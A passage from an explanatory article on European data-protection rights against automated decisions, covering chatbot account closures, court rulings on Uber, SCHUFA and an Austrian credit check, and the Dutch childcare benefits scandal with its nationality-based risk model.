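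Whether losing a chatbot account is significant enough depends on the person. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several Uber drivers who had lost their income when the company closed their accounts over alleged fraud. A freelance programmer who depends on Claude could make a similar argument, but someone who uses it to plan holidays probably couldn't.

A company can also argue that a person took part in the decision. In its letter to the Russian user in Georgia, Anthropic mentioned a review by staff. Uber made this argument, but the Amsterdam court found that its human involvement was little more than symbolic. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. If an AI provider closed accounts largely because of an outside vendor's risk score, the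 vendor might therefore have duties to the user as well.

A second ruling, from 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who couldn't get a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. For the engineer in Portugal, the explanation could be one sentence saying that her account would have stayed open if her phone number had been Portuguese. If the company claims that explaining the decision would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

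Users can also request a copy of their personal data and should normally receive it within a month. The copy should contain more than 235 bytes, though it may leave out material about other people. The law lists ethnic origin, but not nationality, among its most sensitive kinds of data. Using nationality can still be unlawful discrimination, as a Dutch case showed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

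The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. It used a model that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that until October 2018 the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as one of its indicators. Being a foreigner raised the score, although foreigners living legally in the Netherlands could claim the benefit like anyone else.

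The office also used nationality when it looked for organised fraud. In one case, suspicions about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led it to search for all roughly 6,000 applicants with that nationality. Even if every original suspect was guilty, the precision of such a search would have been about 2%.

Staff reviewed the applications that the model flagged, but Amnesty International explained in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* that the reviewers didn't know why an application had received a high score. So they couldn't tell the parents the reason, or discount a score that was high largely because of nationality.

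Parents who tried to prove their innocence faced the same lack of information. In 2017 the Dutch ombudsman examined the cases of 232 families. The office had stopped their payments in 2014, after it began to suspect a childminding agency they used. The families had trouble finding out which documents were missing. Other parents who later asked for their files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out.

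The model's use of nationality caused only part of the damage. The tax office often demanded the whole benefit back over a small error, such as a missing signature, and some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. This rule also hurt Dutch parents. Nobody has established how many families the office investigated because of nationality alone.

The parents had a right to object and then to go to court. But the country's highest administrative court upheld demands for full repayment until October 2019, so judges who thought a demand was excessive had little room to reduce it. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the office, the government and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021. Wronged parents became entitled to at least €30,000 each, about six years after the office stopped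 the 232 families' payments.
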